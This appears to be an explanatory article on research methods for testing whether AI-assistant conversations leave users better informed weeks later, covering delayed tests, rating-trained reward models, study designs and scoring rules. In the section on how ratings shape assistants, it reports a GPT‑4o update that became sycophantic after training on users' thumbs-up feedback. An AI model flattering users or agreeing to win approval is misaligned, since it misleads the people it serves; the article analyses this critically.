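# Measuring whether a conversation with an AI assistant left the user better informed weeks later

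## Why test people weeks later

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about health, money and politics. A researcher can find out fairly directly whether they know more as a result by waiting some weeks, asking them questions with known answers, and counting how many they get right. A test given days, weeks or months after the conversation is called a delayed test, and the time in between is the retention interval. Psychologists have used delayed tests to study memory since the nineteenth century, but few researchers have yet used them to study what people learn from AI assistants. Most of the evidence about how well assistants inform people comes from the conversation itself or the few minutes after it.

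Suppose a voter asks an assistant about a measure on next month's ballot. A yes vote keeps a rent law that the state legislature passed last year, and a no vote repeals it. The voter asks what the law does, which buildings it covers and what each side argues, then spends ten minutes reading the replies. A researcher could now ask for a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five. She could also give the voter a short quiz, either immediately or four weeks later, when the ballot paper arrives.

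These records can disagree. The rating mostly reflects whether the replies felt clear and quick, and perhaps whether they favored the voter's side. A voter who mixed up what yes and no mean on the ballot might give the same five stars as one who had them right, since he doesn't know he is mistaken. A quiz straight after the conversation would reveal the mistake, but he would take it with the wording of the replies still fresh in his mind. Four weeks later he may remember the gist but not the details, or still think the law is a good one but forget why. His score could also have gone up if the conversation sent him to the official voter guide. The rating may be good enough for someone who only wanted help with a letter, but when the vote is a month away, the delayed score comes closest to measuring what the voter will know when he casts it.

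In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) ran an experiment similar to this example. They had 194 people learn about long-debated topics with either a traditional search interface or a chat interface that ran on a language model, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups learned. But they measured only immediate outcomes, so a difference in favour of either tool could still have emerged over the following weeks.

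### Performance and learning

Research on learning has long distinguished between what the two quizzes measure. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed decades of experiments and defined learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports long-term memory and transfer, the use of knowledge in new situations. It defined performance as the temporary fluctuations seen during practice or immediately after it. By this definition, a quiz that the voter takes on closing the chat window measures performance, however good the questions are.

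People who score the same on a test right after studying may remember different amounts later. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1981 experiment in which Bloom and Shuell had high-school students study French vocabulary, either for 30 minutes in one sitting or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups did almost equally well on a test straight after the last session, but seven days later the students who had spread out their study recalled more. If Bloom and Shuell had given only the first test, they would have reported that the schedule made no difference.

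The study method that works better at first sometimes works worse later. In 2007, Rohrer and Taylor taught people to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. People who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice than people who got the shapes in mixed order, but the mixed group solved more a week later. Roediger and Karpicke had found the same reversal with prose passages in 2006. People who had reread a passage remembered it better after five minutes than people who had practised recalling it, but worse after a week.

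Bjork and a co-author proposed a possible explanation in 1992. In their theory, every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and current performance depends on it. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to everything else the person knows, and it slows forgetting. The theory's key assumption is that study adds less to storage strength when the memory already comes to mind easily. Conditions that make recall easy now may therefore do little for recall later.

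A chat with an assistant looks like an extreme case of such conditions, because the full answer appears within seconds of the question. If the theory carries over, our voter could do well on a test right after the chat and still remember little weeks later. But it may not carry over, because the experiments behind it used word lists, school mathematics and motor skills. We can't infer from them how much a person forgets of a ten-minute conversation about a rent law.

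Asking people how well they will remember doesn't help much either. In another experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, Koriat and colleagues had three groups study pairs of words and predict their own recall on a test. The test was immediate for one group, a day later for another and a week later for the third. All three groups predicted the same recall, but actual recall fell as the delay grew.

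### When students feel they learned less and score higher

A user's rating measures learning less directly than a quiz does, and the best-known demonstration comes from a physics classroom. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) studied 149 students in two introductory courses at Harvard. In one room, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the example problems while the students followed along. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. Both rooms used identical slides and handouts. At the next class meeting the rooms swapped methods, so every student experienced both.

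At the end of each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. A team member who had not seen the slides had written the test from a list of learning objectives, and the instructors did not see it.

Students were randomly assigned to rooms. If they had chosen for themselves, the keener ones might have gathered in one room, and a gap in scores would have reflected the students as much as the teaching. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure, and it works better with larger groups. In the spring course, for instance, the two groups had averaged 77.9 and 78.1 per cent on their earlier midterm exams. The same problem arises with assistants, because people who choose to consult one about a ballot measure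 are unlikely to be representative of voters.

Students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower in the active classes than in the lectures, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the SD gives an effect size, which can be compared across tests of different length and difficulty. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.46 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile.

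A repeat of the experiment with other students would give a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how different. Its usual form is

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error,

where the standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary from one repetition to the next. Across many studies, about 95 in 100 intervals of this kind contain the true value. For the gain in test scores, a rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval of 0.3 to 0.6 SD, well clear of zero. An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. Narrowing an interval is expensive, because it takes about four times as many people to halve the standard error.

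Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the students' misjudgment partly to fluency. A smooth explanation is easy to follow, and novices, who have little else to go on, take that ease as a sign that they are learning. The team interviewed 17 students afterwards, and 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively also reported a stronger feeling of learning, by 0.51 SD, whichever method he had used. An assistant's replies are, if anything, more fluent than a lecture, so there is some reason to expect its users to make the same error.

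The physics result is only limited evidence, however. The test came straight after class, so it too measured performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's terms, and the experiment doesn't show what the students knew a month later. It also compared two teaching methods, so it doesn't show that, among people who had the same lecture, those who felt they learned most had learned least. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which students also experienced both methods, but felt they had learned more in the active sessions. It suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. Since feelings match learning in some groups but are opposed to it in others, a test is needed to find out which is true of a given group.

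### How ratings shape the assistant

The unreliability of ratings would matter less if companies only looked at them. But developers also use them to train assistants, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) breaks the method into three steps. First, the model generates several answers to the same question, and people mark which they prefer. Next, the developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. It assigns each answer a number, *r*, and in the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

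1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a lead of one point means that about 73 per cent of people would pick the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers earn a high reward, the number that training is meant to increase. They subtract a penalty if the assistant changes too much from its original version, because otherwise it may lose its ability to use language well.

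The reward model is used to save labour, because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The result is that preferred answers become more probable and the others less so (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Someone compares two explanations of the rent law and picks one, probably within a few minutes. The reward model reproduces that choice across many thousands of similar cases. Nobody checks what the reader of either explanation knew the following month, so training can improve lasting knowledge only to the extent that people prefer the answers that produce it. Often they presumably do, since a clear and correct explanation is pleasant to read as well as useful, but the physics students show that people don't always prefer what teaches them more.

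In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The update's training included an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The clicks were one change among several, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each may have contributed, so the episode is poor evidence about the clicks alone. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That moves the measurement later but still measures satisfaction, and a user can be satisfied weeks later with an explanation they misremember.

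### How little delayed evidence there is

Tutoring is meant to produce lasting knowledge, so one would expect delayed tests to be most common in tutoring research. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited 88 studies of tutors that run on large language models, the technology inside today's assistants. They assigned each study to one of five levels, based on the strongest claim about learners that it supports.

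| Level | What the study provides evidence of | Studies with this as their highest level | Studies at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component of the tutor, or its individual responses | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | Pedagogical quality: the tutor's replies look like good teaching | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | Effects on a later task or on behaviour in the interaction | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | Learning gains that researchers measured in real people | 9 | 10 |
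| 5 | Transfer to new material, or retention after a delay | 1 | 1 |

Of the 88 studies, 76 reach at least pedagogical quality, 10 measure human learning, and one reaches transfer or delayed retention. Adak and colleagues caution that these are not failure rates. Many of the studies had other aims, such as simulating a student or checking an automatic grader, and never claimed to show that anyone learned. The ladder also ranks claims, not research quality, so a careful study at level 2 can be better work than a sloppy one at level 4. A fairer denominator is the 34 studies that report some outcome for the learner or the task. Of those, 10 measured human learning, and still only one reached transfer or delayed retention.

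The figure of one depends partly on a strict definition. Adak and colleagues put at level 4 a five-month trial in high schools that ended with an unassisted final exam. Students must have learned some of the exam material weeks earlier, and a looser definition might have placed the trial higher. The 88 studies are also not a random sample of the field, because the team collected them from major venues and by following citations. Still, the team would have to have missed many studies for the overall picture to change. A Stanford review of AI in schools, also from 2026, similarly concluded that students often perform better while they have the tool, and that evidence about what they can do later without it is limited and mixed.

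*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who took a delayed test about a week after practising mathematics on a computer. The clearest gain appeared among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. In that group, students with an AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without one on the first type of exercise they had practised, but about the same on the matching exercise from a topic they had not practised. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the gain marginally significant, which usually means that the 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero.

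## Deciding what "better informed" means, and compared with what

Whether the AI tutor in Tennessee worked depends on whether it is judged by the exercise students had practised or the one they had not. The voter who asked about the rent law presents the same choice, because "better informed" can mean at least five things, and he could improve on one without improving on the others.

The simplest measure is recall of facts. Four weeks after a voter chats with an assistant about a referendum on a law, a researcher asks which buildings the law covers and marks the answer right or wrong. But the voter may remember the buildings and still wrongly think that a yes vote repeals the law. A belief-accuracy test presents true and false statements and scores how close a person's beliefs are to the truth. It can detect that mistake if the researcher included a statement about it, but it can't show whether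 the voter has reasons for his beliefs or simply took the assistant's word for them.

How sure the user is of their answers also matters. People are well calibrated if, for example, they are right about nine times in ten when they say they are 90 per cent sure. An assistant could make people surer without making them more accurate, and a test that only counts right answers would not detect this. But calibration is a poor goal on its own, because someone who knows nothing about the law can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50 per cent" to every legal statement, as long as half the statements are true.

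Recall and belief-accuracy tests usually cover the same ground as the conversation. A more ambitious aim is for people to judge new claims better. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, which doesn't settle the matter. A person who learns to ask whether the trial studied the right people, rather than just remembering that the drink works, has a rule they can use on other topics. Trattner calls the outcome "delayed unaided judgment", meaning whether people accept, reject or suspend judgment on new claims as the evidence warrants, months later, without the assistant and on topics they never practised.

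Trattner scores it by taking the percentage of claims judged correctly in each of three groups (those that deserve acceptance, rejection and suspended judgment) and averaging the three percentages. Someone who gives the same response every time scores one third. The average can still hide a change in attitude, so Trattner recommends reporting all the responses. In his simulation, making people moderately more cautious without teaching them anything lowered scores by 9.8 points on the claims that deserved acceptance and raised them by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds. The paper contains no data from real people. Its definition is also hard for an ordinary conversation to meet, because our voter could learn all he needs about the rent law and be no better at judging claims about sports drinks.

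Finally, he may know where to look. *Outsourcing cognition* describes research on the "Google effect", in which people who expect to find information online are less likely to remember it. Later replications suggested that they tend to remember where it is stored instead. A voter who remembers only that the official guide explains what a yes or no vote means is still reasonably well prepared, provided he opens it. He would get credit for this on an open-book test but not on a closed-book one. However, his open-book score would also depend on how well he searches and what he happens to find.

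A study can measure several of these outcomes, but it should name the main one in advance, because otherwise the researcher could pick whichever turned out best. For a factual conversation like the voter's, the natural choice is how accurate his beliefs are on the points that could change his vote. When people use an assistant repeatedly to check things, how well they judge new claims makes more sense as the main outcome.

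### With or without the assistant

The voter will probably still have the assistant on his phone when his ballot paper arrives, which is a good reason to let him use it in the test. Psychologists call the use of outside help to reduce mental effort cognitive offloading. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* describes it as a basic part of human thinking, from written reminders to calculators, and notes that it doesn't always harm memory. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended-mind thesis, which holds that an outside resource can, under the right conditions, be part of a person's thinking. If the assistant meets those conditions, a test without it leaves out part of the voter's thinking.

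A drop in scores when the assistant is taken away also does not necessarily mean that people have lost an ability. The drop could occur because they depended on a useful tool or because using it changed them. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two.

The first reason to test users without the assistant is that they need to be able to catch its mistakes. If it confuses a yes vote with a no vote on a ballot measure, only a voter who knows something about the measure is likely to notice. In the position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that people's results with AI can improve while their ability to explain, verify or intervene declines. Even the possibility of this makes a score earned with the assistant's help ambiguous.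 If the assistant answers most of the questions correctly, nearly everyone who has it will score well, whatever they learned a month ago.

People also act without the assistant even when they could use it. The voter may discuss the measure with a neighbour, or fill in the ballot without looking anything up. If he wrongly believes that he knows what yes means, he has no reason to ask again. An aided test that prompts him to consult the assistant would hide the error that decides his vote.

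Some evidence suggests that a missing tool doesn't fully explain lower scores. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people AI help with arithmetic and reading for 10 to 15 minutes, then removed it. These people then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Neither group had the tool by then, but losing it midway may itself be discouraging, and the test came within the same session. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that offloading improved immediate performance but weakened later memory for the offloaded information. Telling people about the test in advance made up for at least part of the loss. A researcher who announces a delayed test may therefore find better memory than ordinary users have.

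A paired test measures people both with and without the assistant, so researchers don't have to choose between the two. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, gives a made-up example in which people practise checking claims and later judge new ones unaided. They get 70 per cent right if they practised with an AI, 70 per cent if they practised without one, and 60 per cent if they had no extra practice. People who practised with the AI also score 20 points higher when they have it than when they don't. Their unaided judgment is as good as that of people who practised without the AI, and better than that of people with no extra practice, but someone who saw only the 20-point gap might conclude that the AI had weakened it. The gap measures how much the tool helps during the test, while measuring the lasting effect of earlier use requires comparison with the other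 groups.

The order of the two parts matters. Trattner also describes a real study of 552 American adults, in which participants given an AI tool judged four claims with its help and then four without it. With one version of the tool, accuracy fell from 88.6 per cent with help to 69.2 per cent without. But the aided claims always came first, so tiredness or practice may account for part of the difference. For the voter, a simpler design would give the assistant to a random half of the participants at the delayed test and compare the two halves.

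Trattner points out that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. But when the aim is to inform, the user's unaided score should come first, with the aided score beside it to show how much the assistant can make up for gaps in the user's knowledge.

### The target quantity

Neither score means much until a researcher says what it is higher or lower than. The quantity to estimate is

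D(t) = average score at time t after the conversation − average score at time t after the alternative,

where t is the retention interval and both averages refer to the same population, questions and rules about outside help. Nobody can both have the conversation and not have it, so researchers assign people to one or the other at random and let each group stand in for what would have happened to the other.

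Comparing people only with their own earlier scores, without a second group, is not enough because people change over a month anyway. The voter sees advertisements, talks to friends, forgets things and gets used to the quiz. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with an AI raised their accuracy on it by about 21 points. When they judged new items without the AI straight after the discussions, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first.

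Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation, but every participant used the AI, so the fall in accuracy could instead have come from boredom or a harder batch of items in week four. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by only 6.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. A second group that judged the same items on the same schedule without the AI would have shown how much of either decline to expect anyway.

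The alternative is as much a part of the question as the conversation is.

| What the other group does | What D(t) then measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The whole effect of the conversation | Includes the effect of merely spending ten minutes on the topic |
| Chats with an assistant about something else | The effect of what the assistant said, apart from the experience of chatting | Any decent source might have done as well |
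| Searches the web | What the assistant adds to the likeliest substitute | People find different pages, so the alternative varies |
| Reads a text on the same topic | What a conversation adds to written information | Depends heavily on the quality of the text |
| Uses another version of the assistant | Which version leaves people knowing more | Both could be worse than no conversation |

A conversation's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. In Trattner's made-up example, D(t) is zero compared with practice without the AI and 10 points compared with no extra practice. His real study has the weakness in the last row. It compared a version that gave its verdict first with one that showed the evidence first, and detected no advantage for the evidence-first version a median of eight days later. Because everyone had practised in some way, the study can't show whether either version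 taught people anything. For the voter, a web search is probably the fairest comparison, since he would otherwise have done one. Adding a group with no relevant task would show whether the conversation or the search was worth his ten minutes.

Users' experience with the assistant also matters, because an estimate from their first conversations may not hold for later ones. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi show that common trial designs give biased estimates when people adapt to an algorithm's advice, for example by trusting it too much or ignoring its alerts.

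### Psychology myths over two months

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) ran an experiment with two comparison conditions and two delayed tests. They recruited 375 adults who believed at least one psychology myth, such as the claim that we use only 10 per cent of our brains. Each person rated 16 such statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained in writing why they believed the one they had rated highest.

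Corbett and Tangen then randomly assigned 125 people to each of three conditions. One group had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, which had the person's reasons for believing their strongest myth and instructions to refute it. Another group read a textbook-style passage on their strongest myth. The third had a neutral chat with the same model about health care, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone rated the 16 statements again immediately afterwards, and Corbett and Tangen invited them back after 10 days and after two months. Among the 311 people who answered every time, the average belief in the strongest myth was as follows.

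| Condition | Before | Straight after | 10 days | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The conversation reduced belief by about 20 points after two months. Belief fell by 34 points among people who had the conversation, but it also fell by 14 points among people who had chatted about firefighters or pets. A researcher with only the first row would attribute the whole 34-point drop to the conversation.

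Part of the fall in the neutral group is probably regression to the mean. Ratings fluctuate from day to day, and the statement that someone rates highest today is likely to be one they happen to rate higher than usual. When they rate it again, the luck is gone and the number tends to come down. If ratings have the same average and spread on both occasions, the expected second rating is

average + r × (first rating − average),

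where r is the correlation between the two occasions. In Corbett and Tangen's pilot study, r was 0.733 over ten days. The neutral group's average across all 16 statements was about 46.5, so a first rating of 89.1 would lead us to expect about 78 ten days later, very close to the 77.7 they gave. The match is partly luck, because the myths people believed most strongly were probably popular ones with higher averages, and those would regress less. Some people may also have looked the statement up. Random assignment deals with this problem, since all three groups chose their strongest myth in the same way and should regress alike apart from the effects of the conversation or the text.

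The choice of outcome also mattered in this experiment. Belief in the other 15 myths hardly changed, and Corbett and Tangen detected no difference between the groups. The conversation corrected one belief without making people noticeably better at rejecting other myths, so a test of new claims would have found little. People who had discussed their myth rated their confidence in explaining the topic 13 points higher than the textbook readers did. But the neutral group gave the highest confidence ratings, for topics such as cats and dogs, so the ratings may reflect the experience of chatting more than what people learned.

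Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026. They used all 375 people and adjusted for how strongly each had believed the myth at the start, so their figures differ slightly from the raw averages. The conversation's advantage is how many points lower belief in the myth was in the conversation group than in the comparison group.

| Advantage of the conversation over | Straight after | 10 days | Two months |
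|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 36.6 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| Textbook passage | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 |

The advantage over the neutral chat shrank by 15.8 points, or more than two-fifths, but only part of that decline came from people the assistant had corrected. D(t) is the difference between two averages, so it changes when either one does. Belief rebounded by 6.0 points among people who had discussed their myth, and fell by 9.8 points in the neutral group, which the assistant had not corrected. The exact split is uncertain because 20 per cent of the neutral group had dropped out by two months, compared with 12 per cent of the conversation group. Under different assumptions about the missing people, the neutral group accounts for between 39 and 64 per cent of the decline.

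In the textbook comparison, Corbett and Tangen found a significant advantage for the conversation straight afterwards and at 10 days. At two months they called it "no longer statistically reliable" and concluded that the two groups had converged. Yet among the people who answered every time, the advantage was 8.7 points straight afterwards and 8.1 points at two months. Significance depends on an estimate's uncertainty as well as its size. The two-month result came from fewer people than the first test, and Corbett and Tangen had widened the interval to allow for making several comparisons. The interval ran from 17.3 points in the conversation's favour to 1.1 points against it, which includes both zero and the original 9.8-point advantage.

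To find out whether an advantage has faded, a researcher has to estimate how much it changed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimated that the advantage shrank by 1.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a gain of 5.1 to a loss of 8.2. Belief rebounded by similar amounts in both groups, 6.0 points after the conversation and 4.5 after the textbook passage. These results give no good evidence that the advantage faded, but they don't rule out a loss of 8.2 points, which would have removed most of it.

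Showing that the advantage lasted takes a different test, called an equivalence test. The researcher sets the largest change that would be too small to matter and checks whether the whole confidence interval, usually the 90 per cent one, lies within that limit in both directions. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction, but not one of more than 5. They chose these limits after seeing the data, and a loss of 7.5 points would be about three-quarters of the original advantage. If the estimate stayed the same, ruling out a change of more than 5 points would take roughly 1,000 people instead of 375.

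Even a lasting advantage would only show that the assistant did better than this particular text. The passages explained the relevant science without mentioning the myth, while the assistant argued against it directly. A text that also argued against the myth might have reduced the assistant's advantage.

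## Writing questions that measure accuracy and not agreement

Corbett and Tangen asked only about myths, so every fall in belief counted as an improvement. People who had become suspicious of any statement about psychology would also have believed the myths less. That probably did not happen in their experiment, because belief in the myths that people had not discussed hardly changed, but including a few true statements would have shown whether it did. The wording and scoring of the questions determine whether a delayed test can separate better-informed people from more doubtful ones.

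### Multiple choice

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested California voters on three measures from the state's November 2024 ballot, one of which would have let cities expand rent control. One question was "What fraction of Californians live in communities that already have local rent control?" The options were a quarter (the right answer), a third, half and two-thirds.

Someone who knows nothing will still pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, then

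share correct = share known + (1 − share known) / k,

where k is the number of options. A group that scores 66 per cent on four-option questions would really know about 55 per cent of the answers. Guessing doesn't create a difference between two groups that guess equally often, but it shrinks a real one. A gap of 12 points in knowledge becomes a gap of 9 points in scores.

A "don't know" option removes some of the guessing, but people differ in how readily they use it. Suppose two voters have no idea about the same eight questions. One ticks "don't know" every time and gets none right, while the other guesses and gets two right on average. If a fluent assistant makes people more willing to guess, their scores will rise although they have learned nothing. One remedy is to give no points for "don't know" and subtract something for wrong answers:

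score = right − wrong / (k − 1).

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a third of a point, a guesser with two right and six wrong answers scores zero. Another way to handle guessing is to make everyone choose an answer and ask how sure they are.

Ash and colleagues kept "don't know" options and asked people how certain they were on a four-point scale. They randomly assigned 1,463 voters to read the official digital voter guide or to use BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT‑4o mini and drew on the same guide. The voters answered two basic questions and three in-depth ones, whose answers came later in the guide, with their assigned source open. The groups did about equally well on the basic questions. On the in-depth ones, guide readers got 75.7 per cent right and BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher.

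BallotBot users were no more certain of their answers on average, but on in-depth questions they were overconfident (highly certain of a wrong answer) about half as often. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that BallotBot helped people judge their own performance. But overconfidence fell by 13.6 points and wrong answers fell by 13.7, so BallotBot users may just have had fewer wrong answers to be sure of. To test whether they had become better at noticing their mistakes, a researcher would have to compare the share of wrong answers that each group was sure about.

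About a week later, 1,169 of the voters answered three questions without the guide or the chatbot. The BallotBot group scored 0.3 points lower than the guide group (95 per cent confidence interval from about 3.6 points lower to 3.0 points higher) and misjudged its answers about as often. Its advantage of nearly 14 points when voters could consult their sources was no longer detectable. The study had no group without either source, so it can't show how much the two groups had learned.

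### True and false statements

A belief-accuracy test can ask how much people agree with true and false statements, such as "A no vote repeals the rent law". The simplest score is a person's average agreement with the true statements minus their average agreement with the false ones.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials that used this format with 2,858 UK residents. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate 16 statements, half of them false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings change when people merely see the statements twice.

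In the main trial, 1,147 people researched topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Research made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones. The gap between the two widened by 0.26 more on researched topics than on the others, in the units of the team's statistical model. Chatbots widened it by 0.02 more than search did, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The remaining 1,711 people used GPT‑4o with standard instructions or with instructions to flatter or persuade them, and Luettgau and colleagues again detected no difference. The persuasive version was instructed to use only accurate information, so this result provides little evidence about chatbots that lie.

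Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge as much as search does, but their data don't establish that. They decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and their interval for the difference extends well beyond that range on both sides, so the result fails an equivalence test. Relative to the average gain of 0.26, chatbots could have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Participants also gave their second ratings in the same session, after about 18 to 20 minutes of research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* lists long-term effects as a subject for future research.

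### Answers that express loyalty

A voter who supports the rent law may agree that it has kept rents down because his side makes that claim, without knowing how rents have changed. Researchers call this expressive responding. It distorts results most when all the true statements favor one side, because that side's supporters then look well informed.

The usual protection is to balance the statements so that half of the true ones and half of the false ones suit supporters of the law, and the rest suit its opponents. A voter who agrees with whatever favours the law will then accept half of each, which shows no ability to tell true from false. Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from think tanks with different political leanings and asked about opinions separately. Doing research made participants' opinions somewhat more progressive, by about the same amount with a chatbot as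 with search. If the test had mixed opinions with facts, that shift would have looked like learning or like error, depending on who wrote the statements.

Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to say what they think is true instead of repeating their party's position. Ash and colleagues paid 20 cents for each correct answer in their first quiz. But when people take a delayed test at home, payment also gives them a reason to look up the answers.

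Neither precaution helps if the answer key favors one side. Another BallotBot question asked how the minimum wage affects small businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32", a measure to raise it. The answer marked correct was that local economies would gain from more spending and more jobs, which is what the measure's supporters argued. An opponent who answered that higher costs would hurt small businesses lost the point for giving his own side's argument. The question should have asked what supporters claimed, since people can know an argument without accepting it.

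### Separating discernment from doubt

Suppose people believe 60 per cent of true statements and 40 per cent of false ones before they talk to an assistant. After talking to version A, they believe 75 per cent of the true statements and 25 per cent of the false ones. After version B, the figures are 45 and 26 per cent. Version B made people doubt true statements about as much as false ones, but a researcher who tested only false statements would rate the two versions almost equally.

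Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, puts numbers on the difference. It assumes that every statement strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that true statements seem more plausible on average. The plausibility of true statements follows one bell curve and that of false statements another, with the same spread. A person believes whatever lies above some threshold. Two quantities then describe the person's answers:

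d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true statements that people believe, and F is the share of false statements they believe. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The distance between the two curves, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discernment. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when people lean neither way, positive when they tend to doubt statements and negative when they tend to believe them.

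| | True statements believed | False statements believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| After version A | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| After version B | 45% | 26% | 0.52 | 0.38 |

For version B, z(0.45) is −0.13 and z(0.26) is −0.64, which gives a d′ of 0.52 and a criterion of 0.38. People were no better than before at telling true claims from false ones, and their threshold for believing any claim had risen. Someone who mostly meets false claims will make fewer mistakes with a higher threshold, but that isn't the same as being better informed, so a study should report both d′ and the criterion.

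The formula fails when someone believes all the true statements or none of the false ones, because z is then infinite. With only eight statements of each kind, this happens often. A common fix is to add half a statement to the number believed and one to the total, so that eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94 per cent. Scores are comparable only between people who judged the same statements, because easier statements produce higher scores. For example, one of Luettgau and colleagues' false statements was that documented evidence shows 5G networks spreading Covid-19, and almost everyone would get a high d′ on a test full of claims like that.

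### Stated probabilities

Simply agreeing or disagreeing doesn't show how sure a person is. A researcher can instead ask, "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that a no vote repeals the rent law?" The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of

(p − o)²

over all the statements, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A no vote does repeal the law, so a voter who answers 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and one who answers 20 per cent scores 0.64.

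Say that two voters each judge four statements. Both put 90 per cent on the right answer to three of them and get the fourth wrong, one with 90 per cent confidence and the other with 60. An ordinary quiz gives both of them three out of four. Their Brier scores are

(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.21

(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36) / 4 ≈ 0.10

The voter who had some doubts about his mistake scores about twice as well. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50 per cent every time can look perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.25, worse than either of them.

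Squaring the error matters because people then get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting their actual confidence. A voter who is 70 per cent sure can expect a score of 0.21 if he says so and 0.30 if he claims to be certain. If the score were the plain distance between p and o, he could expect 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggerated one, so paying people by that score would reward them for overstating their confidence.

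Many people don't think in percentages, though, and some write 50 when they mean they have no idea. The Brier score also combines knowledge and calibration in one number, so a study should report calibration separately.

### Free text

A free-text question might be "A friend asks what happens to the rent law if most people vote yes. What would you tell her?" The marker could give one point for saying that the law stays in force and another for saying which buildings it covers, and take one off for each false statement. Users can't answer correctly just by recognising the answer in a list, but someone who knows a lot and writes little will score badly.

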